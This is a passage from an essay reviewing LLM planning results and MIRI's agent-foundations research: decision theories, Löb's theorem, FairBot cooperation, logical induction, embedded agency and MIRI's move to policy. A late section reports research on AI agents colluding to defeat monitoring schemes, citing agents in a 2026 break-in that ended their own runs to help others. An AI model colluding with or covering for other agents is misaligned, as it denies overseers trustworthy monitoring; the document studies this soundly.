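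That conclusion soon went out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on 360 problems based on the most recent planning competition. The problems were new, so the models could not have seen the answers, and a separate program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the strongest classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners. When the researchers replaced all the names with meaningless ones, so that knowing about trucks or blocks was no help, the models did worse, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still competitive.

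Evidence like this can show that a rival has overtaken a program, since planning researchers ran the comparison on their own community's problems. The lead is narrow, at 68 percent against 65. Classical planners also keep an advantage that these scores don't measure, because their plans are correct by construction if the problem description is correct, and some planners can prove that no plan exists. A language model's plan has to be checked, and the checking program uses the same preconditions and effects as classical planners, so the formalism is still useful even when a language model finds the plan.

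The same three researchers have also used language models to improve classical planners. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), they asked a model to write several short programs that estimate the distance to the goal in one subject, such as delivering packages. They tried each program on practice problems and used the best one to guide an ordinary search. The search solved many more new problems than it did with the best general-purpose estimates, even though their planner was written in slow, unoptimized code. A poor estimate can slow such a search but can't make it return an incorrect plan. In 1985 Chapman had suggested giving up generality and having users supply special methods for each subject. This was unattractive when an expert had to write each method by hand, but it is much more practical when a language model can write them.

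## Decision theory for AI systems: the problems, the results and the obstacles

A classical planner works from a description of the world that leaves out the planner itself. This works for stacking blocks, but an AI system in the real world is part of the world it reasons about. People and other programs may predict it, copy it or read its code, and it may build a more capable successor. In 2014 MIRI published a plan to work out mathematically how such an agent should reason. Its researchers and their collaborators later proved some surprising theorems and answered one of their main questions in principle. But there is still no generally accepted account of what it means for such an agent to act differently than it does, and a theory of choice seems to need one.

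### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014), argued that testing would not be enough for a system smarter than people, because the system might find strategies its programmers had never imagined. It gave a small example in which two engineers used a program modeled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The winning design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this design.

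Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what problem an AI system is supposed to solve, and why a particular design solves it. The second question had to wait until such systems existed, but they thought work on the first could begin at once. They took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but it shows what practical chess programs approximate.

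MIRI sought a similar ideal for intelligence in general. It assumed that understanding this ideal would help people make real systems safe. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that where mistakes can kill people, it is "crucial that the theory come first". Their claim is slightly weaker in the retitled version of the report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, where only "certain theoretical insights" need to come first.

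When MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the report, it listed a supporting paper for each of six topics:

- realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world that contains it
- decision theory: what makes a choice rational, given an agent's beliefs and goals
- logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted
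- Vingean reflection (after the writer Vernor Vinge): how an agent can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself
- corrigibility: how to build an agent that doesn't resist correction
- value learning: how an agent can learn what people want

### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the $1 million in the closed box if and only if they predicted that the agent would take only the closed box.

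An agent that follows evidential decision theory asks what it should expect, given that it acts in a certain way. The averages are

closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so it takes only the closed box. An agent that follows causal decision theory asks what its action will cause. The money is already in place, so the action can't change the probability *p* that the closed box is full. Taking the closed box is worth $1,000,000*p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The causal agent therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000. The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. The evidential calculation favors the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

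Evidential agents do badly in other problems. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a wealthy trading program that assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. The letter explains this rule. An evidential program reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. A program that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

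A causal program ignores the letter, but it gives in to a different threat. Suppose the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day, and will release it only if the program is certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal program pays. The researcher can foresee this, and so releases the virus. A program that was certain to refuse would never have faced the threat.

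In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory to deal with cases like these. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation an agent might observe, and an updateless agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. Refusing to pay is the better policy, so the agent refuses even after the virus is out. The agent also treats its choice as the output of an algorithm, and assumes that the output of every copy of that algorithm, and every accurate prediction of it, changes along with its choice. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI presented in 2017, is similar but relies mainly on this second idea.

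| Theory | What the agent asks | Newcomb's problem | Letter | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | What should I expect, given that I do this? | Closed box only | Pays | Pays |
| Causal | What will this action cause? | Both boxes | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateless | Which policy would have looked best in advance? | Closed box only | Refuses | Refuses |
| Functional | Which output of my decision function has the best results? | Closed box only | Refuses | Refuses |

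Many philosophers don't accept that the last two rows are better. One of them, Wolfgang Schwarz, starts from the standard view in *On Functional Decision Theory* that being irrational can sometimes be an advantage. A man known to refuse blackmailers, whatever the consequences, may never be blackmailed. But a man who is already facing blackmail, and will be ruined unless he pays a small sum, should pay. It doesn't help him that more stubborn people rarely get into his position.

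The two sides are partly answering different questions, since one judges an act and the other judges a disposition. A programmer chooses an AI system's disposition, and one who believes in causal decision theory would also want the program to refuse. Schwarz's objection therefore has less force when designing an AI system than when advising a person.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that an AI system that uses causal decision theory would only partly repair this problem in itself. If it expects somebody to copy its code tomorrow, it will rewrite itself today to resist threats based on the copy. But it won't do this for a copy made yesterday, because nothing it does now can cause that copy to change. They therefore argued against leaving decision theory for AI systems to work out.

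However, neither updateless nor functional decision theory fully specified how to make a decision. Both depend on knowing what else in the world would change if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. An exact copy would change, and presumably so would the same algorithm written in another programming language. It is much less clear how to treat an opponent with only a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for determining what would change, so they tried replacing the question with one about proofs.

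### Löb's theorem

The German logician Martin Löb published the theorem behind most of MIRI's results about proofs in 1955. Let □P stand for "P is provable in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is that

if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Löb showed that a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, and add "P is false" as an extra axiom. The larger system can prove that P is not provable in Peano arithmetic, and if P isn't provable there, adding "P is false" can't create a contradiction. The larger system has therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. So "P is false" contradicts Peano arithmetic, and Peano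 arithmetic proves P. Conversely, as the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, taking P to be a contradiction turns Löb's theorem back into Gödel's.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

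Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Researchers had known since the 1980s that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but such a program defects against an opponent that differs in one character. The obvious way to simulate the opponent also fails, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do against each other, since each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Vladimir Slepnev had already found the answer in an unpublished draft. Let A mean that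 the first FairBot cooperates, and B that the second does.

1. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and a proof of B.
2. Each program finds the proof it needs about the other, so both cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
3. Anyone can verify steps 1 and 2 by reading the code, so Peano arithmetic proves that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

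The two programs can be in different programming languages, and can even use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof, and no consistent system of this kind can prove that a given statement is unprovable in it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

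These idealized programs could search through infinitely many proofs. In 2016 Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, removed that assumption in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two FairBots that examine only proofs up to length *k* still cooperate if *k* is large enough.

This was progress by the amended version of Lakatos's test, because others had posed the problem decades earlier and the later results removed unrealistic assumptions instead of protecting the claim from counterexamples. But the results did not lead to a theory of which program to choose. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which one such program could be the best and ran into several obstacles.

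### Why an agent cannot fully trust its successor

The same theorem causes trouble for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. Suppose the agent acts only when it has proved, from certain axioms, that the action is safe. It is considering a more intelligent successor that would follow the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because if it could work them all out, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. It needs a general argument like this:

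1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

Step 2 amounts to □P → P for every statement P of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this implication only for actions it can already prove safe. So it can't approve the successor, even if nothing is wrong with it. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

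An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms if it has just one axiom the successor lacks, the axiom that whatever the successor's system proves is true. The successor, lacking that axiom, can only trust a still weaker successor of its own. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each built on the last, can approve ten generations, but each generation can prove less than the one before, when a self-improving system should become able to prove more.

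Soares and Fallenstein accepted that this might look like an artifact of formal logic, since practical agents would mostly reason with probabilities. They answered that people already use formal verification when they need extreme reliability, as with autopilot software, and that early attempts at probabilistic logic had run into similar obstacles. The problem also extends beyond Peano arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction.

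The bridge assumption is still weak here. Today's AI systems are neural networks trained on data, and nobody asks one to prove from a list of axioms that its successor is safe before developers train that successor. The obstacle would matter to a developer who wanted such a proof.

### Five dollars or ten

Soares and Fallenstein also tried to use proofs to define the best choice. Their agent looks for proofs of statements like "if my program outputs this policy, the result will be that", starting with the best results, and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. This method doesn't require locating every copy of the agent, because any proof about the result has to take the copies into account. The agent also correctly refuses to pay the blackmailer who uses the virus.

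If an agent is a program, its output is a mathematical fact, like the digits of π. Suppose it can take either five dollars or ten, and it will take five. Then "it takes ten dollars" is a false mathematical statement, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies every statement. So "if it takes ten dollars, it gets nothing" and "if it takes ten dollars, it gets a million" are both true.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can make an agent choose badly. The agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It first searches at length for a proof that taking the five leads to one amount and taking the ten leads to a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

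1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own axioms are enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

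Almost the same reasoning makes two FairBots cooperate. The agent can't discover its mistake by thinking harder, because the proof has no error, or from experience, because it never takes the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant considered several repairs. In one, the agent looks for any proof about the two amounts, shortest first, and acts on what it finds. This works here because the legitimate proof is very short. But in a world that is harder to analyze, the legitimate proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does.

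Some people suggest making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. But suppose an agent nearly always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may conclude that going right is a bad idea, because it is broken whenever it goes right.

A third repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it sees the results. This helps in many cases, but an unpredictable action can have different results from a reliable habit. Suppose an interviewer can read the code of a candidate for a security guard job. A random theft might not hurt the candidate's chances, because the interviewer can't foresee it, but a policy of stealing would lose the candidate the job.

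People easily take the ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant thought the example showed that we don't fully understand what it means to consider an action one won't take, even when everything else about the situation is known. They were not worried that future AI systems would fail to take the ten dollars.

### Logical induction

MIRI's clearest success was on logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rest of mathematics, so an ideal reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners have limited time to calculate, so they need a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims they haven't yet worked out.

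*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices. At a probability of 50 percent, a share costs 50 cents. Each day the reasoner learns some new theorems and may change its prices. The logical induction criterion is, roughly, that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out a day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

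Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 50 cents on the statement that a digit of π is a 7, and does this for digit after digit. A trader could sell one share in each statement. The trader would keep the 50 cents about nine times in ten and lose 50 cents otherwise, for an average profit of 40 cents a share. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to lower its prices toward 10 cents. Or suppose the reasoner is certain both that a program will print 0 and that it will print 1. A trader could sell both shares for $2 and would pay out at most $1.

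Garrabrant and colleagues then proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. The algorithm gives a budget to each trading strategy on a growing list and combines the strategies into a single trader. Every day, it searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states the result for any process that supplies theorems over time.

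Many good properties follow from this one criterion. The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and the reasoner learns patterns long before it can prove them. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones without running into the usual paradoxes, which partly solves the problem of trusting a successor. An earlier candidate solution had turned out to be impossible to compute, even approximately. Other people had proposed several of these properties as requirements decades earlier, some as early as 1950, so it is hard to argue that the program was solving only problems it had created.

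Garrabrant and colleagues called their answer partial and "ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses resources very inefficiently because it has to consider so many traders and search for suitable prices. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, so a reasoner that meets the criterion may still be badly wrong on any particular day.

The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. Using it in an agent brings back the five-and-ten problem in another form. A bet on what the agent will get if it takes the ten is called off when the agent takes the five. If the agent always takes the five, no trader ever profits by correcting a mistaken price for that bet, so the criterion doesn't force the agent to correct it.

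### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant restated MIRI's research problems in *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared as an illustrated online series in 2018. They compared two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so other things can alter her and she can alter herself.

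Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, describes an agent like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI can't be computed, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant felt they understood Alexei and wanted to understand Emmy equally well.

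"Embedded Agency" (2018) sorted the open problems into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Robust delegation included Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning. Subsystem alignment, which was not one of the six topics in MIRI's 2014 research agenda, concerns the danger that an agent searching for a good way to do something will find, and start running, another agent with its own goals. Logical uncertainty was still listed as an open problem two years after logical induction, now under embedded world-models, which covers the problems of fitting a model of the world into an agent smaller than that world.

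The restatement also showed a new difficulty for updateless decision theory. An updateless agent does whatever its earlier self would have chosen in advance, which makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. Emmy's earlier self could not, because Emmy has to be able to think of possibilities that never occurred to her before.

The bridge assumption had also changed. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein warned that systems using unsatisfactory methods of reasoning about counterfactuals could systematically act in undesirable ways. *Embedded Agency* uses its examples mainly to reveal confusion about what agents are. This claim is easier to defend but gives a funder less to check, because it does not specify which real system would be safer once the confusion was gone.

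Researchers outside MIRI have since made some of these problems more precise. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove that failures often informally attributed to AIXI do occur, mainly for a variant that treats its own actions as part of the history it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also starts from AIXI. Its agents predict their own actions and observations, and they can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma because they expect similar agents to reason as they do.

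### The 2014 problem list in 2026

The agenda stated its main questions as named technical problems, so it is possible to go back and check them.

| Problem in the 2014 agenda | Main results since | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements | Logical induction | Solved in principle, but too slow to use |
| What would follow if a fixed program gave a different output | The five-and-ten problem and the failure of several repairs | No accepted answer |
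| The Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor | Self-trust in logical induction, and logics that avoid the contradiction | Partly answered |
| Learning about a world that contains the learner | Wyeth and Hutter's work on AIXI, and agents that predict themselves | Open, with new results in 2025 |
| Finding the things a goal refers to in a model that describes the world differently | Restated in *Embedded Agency* | Open |

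One solution in principle and several partial ones would be a respectable record for a small group in pure mathematics. The agenda gave no dates, so nobody could say that an answer was overdue, whereas people could say that of Cyc by the mid-1990s. The agenda had described its problems as tractable, meaning concrete and open to immediate progress. That was true of logical uncertainty, but most of the progress on counterfactuals was in showing why proposed answers fail.

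Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper has a short section on what to do if the problem is too hard, or if smarter-than-human systems arrive before anyone solves it. They suggested having the AI system work out which decision theory people would have wanted. But people would first have to trust the system to do that well, and Soares and Fallenstein doubted that existing decision theory was good enough to justify even that trust.

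In 2023 Wei Dai wrote that the updateless approach had mainly shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realized. By Dai's account, the field had gone from one major open problem, Newcomb's, to many, most of them far from solved. Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track, and had mostly stopped working on the subject.

One problem on Dai's list concerns a mixed population. Suppose 99 percent of agents are updateless and 1 percent are causal, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The updateless agents reason that most opponents will choose as they do, so they cooperate and average 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The causal agents defect and average 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98. One reply is that the causal agents gain only because others mistake them for updateless ones, and that being mistaken for another type can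 benefit any agent. But a few updateless agents among many causal ones would get no such benefit, because they would defect like everyone else and get 1. So a causal agent in the first population has no reason to convert, which counts against the claim that updateless decision theory is an improvement.

Another item on the list, the commitment race, resembles a game that Slepnev described in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A person who has heard that their opponent is an updateless agent and a perfect predictor writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The better predictor does worse, so each player has a reason to commit early and to think less about the other.

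Lakatos saw a similar pattern in Carnap's inductive logic, and he would have asked whether the new problems are more interesting than the old one. The five-and-ten problem arguably is more interesting, because it reveals a gap in the foundations of every decision theory in the table, not just a dispute about a strange predictor. But a more basic problem can also be further from a solution. Dai acknowledged that the updateless approach had looked like a clear advance at first, when it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew how long the others would stay open. Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian approach is one of the formal agendas still active, replied that later work had made real progress on Dai's problems and supported the intuition behind updateless decision theory.

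### Uses that nobody planned

The work on program cooperation has spread furthest. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on groups of learning agents, uses the FairBot proof to show that programs that read one another can have a stable reason to cooperate.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, rebuilt the theory for programs with limited resources so that the proof checker Lean could verify it. They also settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open in 2022 about a match between a program like FairBot and one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

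Barasz and colleagues treated mutual cooperation as the good outcome, whereas Duclaux and colleagues treat it as a model of collusion. They study collusion because developers increasingly use some AI agents to monitor or challenge others, and this fails if the agents cover for one another. They cite the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, some of which ended their own runs to get information for others.

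To bring the theory closer to such cases, they gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, where no program gains by changing on its own. It also led to more cooperation in simulations where successful programs become more common. They concluded that designers of monitoring schemes should pay attention to how much agents can learn about one another.

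This counts as a success under Zahar's amendment, since nobody designed FairBot to study the monitoring of AI agents. But it falls far short of the 2014 target, because it helps people predict what certain programs will do and doesn't define the best choice. The link between the model and real systems is also untested. Language models that collude don't do so by searching for proofs about each other's code, and a designer might have decided to limit what they know about one another without using Löb's theorem.

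## Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed course

MIRI no longer has a team working on the problems in its 2014 agenda. Its agent foundations researchers left at the end of June 2024, eleven years after agent foundations had become its main focus. MIRI's leaders publicly explained each change of plan, so outsiders can see what they thought was going wrong and when. The leaders gave different reasons at different times, and readers have sometimes applied their harshest verdict to research it wasn't about.

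### From agent foundations to policy

MIRI had changed its plans before, as its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about the risks from such AI.

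| Period | MIRI's main focus | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, and helping alignment research get started elsewhere | The main research program |
| 2017–2020 | New research that relied heavily on engineering | Continued alongside |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan | Team stayed the same size, with no effort to expand it |
| 2023 to June 2024 | Policy and communications | Team remained, but senior leaders were losing hope in the work |
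| From July 2024 | Policy and communications | Former members continued independently |

In 2017, MIRI moved away from pure theory. Nearly all modern AI depends on gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network to reduce its errors. The method works well, but nobody designs the resulting reasoning, which is hard to follow. MIRI hoped to find a different basis for building AI, with reasoning that people could understand. It called 2017 a transitional year because the new projects needed much more programming, and it hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. In November 2018, Soares explained the new directions and a decision not to publish new results by default in MIRI's *2018 Update*.

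### What had "largely failed"

In December 2020, MIRI reported that the new research had made limited progress. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

He was referring to the directions that began in 2017, not to the decision theory work. In the same update, MIRI called two pieces of theory its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not take the boundary between an agent and its environment as given. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which concerns agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one. MIRI also expanded *Embedded Agency* that year.

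*What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, at first mistakenly said that MIRI had given up on its approach to agent foundations. The questioner then corrected the wording and pointed readers to a comment from MIRI about its continuing work on the original agenda.

The failure of the 2017 directions mattered to the theorists because an AI system designed to have understandable reasoning would have been the most natural place to use a theory of ideal reasoning. Once MIRI stopped expecting to find such a design, the theory had to be useful for neural networks instead, where its bridge assumption was weakest. The failure doesn't show that the earlier theorems were useless or that further ones were out of reach.

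### The reasons MIRI gave

MIRI's first complaint about the 2017 directions was that they were slow. In December 2019 it had reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, and a year later its senior staff were more pessimistic.

Slow progress mattered because the research had a deadline. Soares wrote that if alignment work goes slowly enough, researchers are better off giving it up for a project with a real chance of influencing the first AI systems that match people's general abilities. In a fall 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that such systems were nine years away. In June 2024, MIRI explained its parting with the agent foundations team almost entirely by the lack of time, saying that AI had advanced rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from this kind of work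 soon enough.

Doubts about the theory played a smaller part. Soares could not tell whether the 2017 project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was very hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue the work.

The right response depends on which of these explanations is correct. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another group could try again. If the idea was sound but very hard, it might suit a funder who expects to have more time. If the theory was flawed, nobody should repeat the attempt. MIRI did not have to determine which explanation was correct, because the deadline would have led it to move its main effort in any of these cases. Anyone who wants to take up the work does need to know, but they have little evidence because MIRI did most of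 the work in private.

In 2020 MIRI's research leaders moved on from the program without having found a better approach. They were just as pessimistic about other people's approaches, and better prospects elsewhere became a factor only later. Lakatos would have let them stay until a rival overtook the program, but they thought they could not wait for one.

In 2023 MIRI decided that policy offered more hope than technical research. The public and policymakers had taken warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI where the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human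 AI. It thought this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

So MIRI treated agent foundations mainly as a program that had run out of time. Its leaders may well have been right, but outsiders can't check that judgment, because MIRI published an estimate of the time left (its poll) but not of the work remaining.

### Why MIRI did not keep a small team

Lack of money did not force the decision. MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its plans for alignment research.

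MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with its own funding, under MIRI's legal and financial sponsorship. They chose instead to part ways, while praising the team's "stellar work".

A reader of the announcement asked why MIRI, which wanted to pause AI development, would not support research that could use the extra time. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. This answer suggests that the deadline wasn't the only objection, since a successful pause would move it. But MIRI thought a pause unlikely, so it may have given little weight to research that depended on one.

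Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the 2024 strategy update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Among other things, she suggested that MIRI draw on its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

Some people who valued the team also argued for separation. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the researchers. This reader concluded that the researchers could raise their own money and choose their own problems instead of working for an organization that had little hope in their work.

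The change still took up researchers' time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that taking part in the decision process, and then looking for grants and jobs, had taken up much of the research time in the first half of the year. Demski had been out of work for more than a month and had not yet secured funding, but planned to continue much the same research, on when one intelligent system can trust another, including a modified version of itself.

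### The assessment for Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had doubts about the program much earlier. In 2017 the head of its technical AI safety work published an assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which covers the topics in the 2014 agenda except corrigibility and value learning. Staff had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, but the results persuaded few of them. The assessor instead used a simpler argument, that people who don't understand how an AI system should reason will probably make serious mistakes in designing it.

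The assessor agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But the assessor saw only about a 25 percent chance that a theory of this kind would apply to advanced AI. After allowing for the lack of support from AI researchers, the assessor estimated about a 20 percent chance that a mature version would significantly help if people did little other alignment research. Since people would do other research, the estimate relevant to funding was about 10 percent.

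The assessor was doubtful mainly because they could not find any case in which a complete set of axioms describing an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in that system. AIXI, the ideal learning agent, came close to what MIRI wanted, and two accomplished machine learning researchers had called it a source of inspiration, but it did not seem to apply to real systems. The assessor thought that trying to apply such descriptions would be very informative and was the most likely way to raise the estimate.

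This is a good test for a formal program because researchers can run it before superintelligence exists. The later research on collusion between AI agents probably comes closest to passing, but it doesn't pass yet.

Open Philanthropy's other main worry was that few AI researchers advocated for MIRI's work. It had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found particular results novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risks compared with other technical research.

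A program can lack advocates for reasons unrelated to its quality. MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in a style academics found unfamiliar. The assessor believed MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. But other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility and specifying what people value, had attracted prominent AI researchers despite the same barriers, which makes it harder to blame the lack of support on MIRI's style alone.

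Soares replied that MIRI wanted a general understanding that would help with many failures in future AI systems, and did not expect each theoretical problem to correspond to one particular failure. He compared the danger to the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a seemingly small choice from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. He also pointed to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as basic theory that later proved useful. These are good examples of useful theory, but they don't show that MIRI's theory was likely to be useful.

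Despite the 10 percent estimate, the assessor favored continuing support at about the existing scale, which would be enough to gather more evidence, and was ambivalent about paying for growth. Few other funders or researchers would support the work if Open Philanthropy did not, and several thoughtful people at MIRI were much more optimistic.

MIRI remained well funded. In December 2017, it passed the third and final target of its annual fundraiser (MIRI, 2017). In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million, more than two thirds of that year's total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and other contributors gave about $1.1 million. By then MIRI's largest research effort was the 2017 directions, so these grants don't show that Open Philanthropy had become more confident in agent foundations. A donor who saw the total rising also could not have inferred that the theory was progressing.

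### A year on a MIRI theory project

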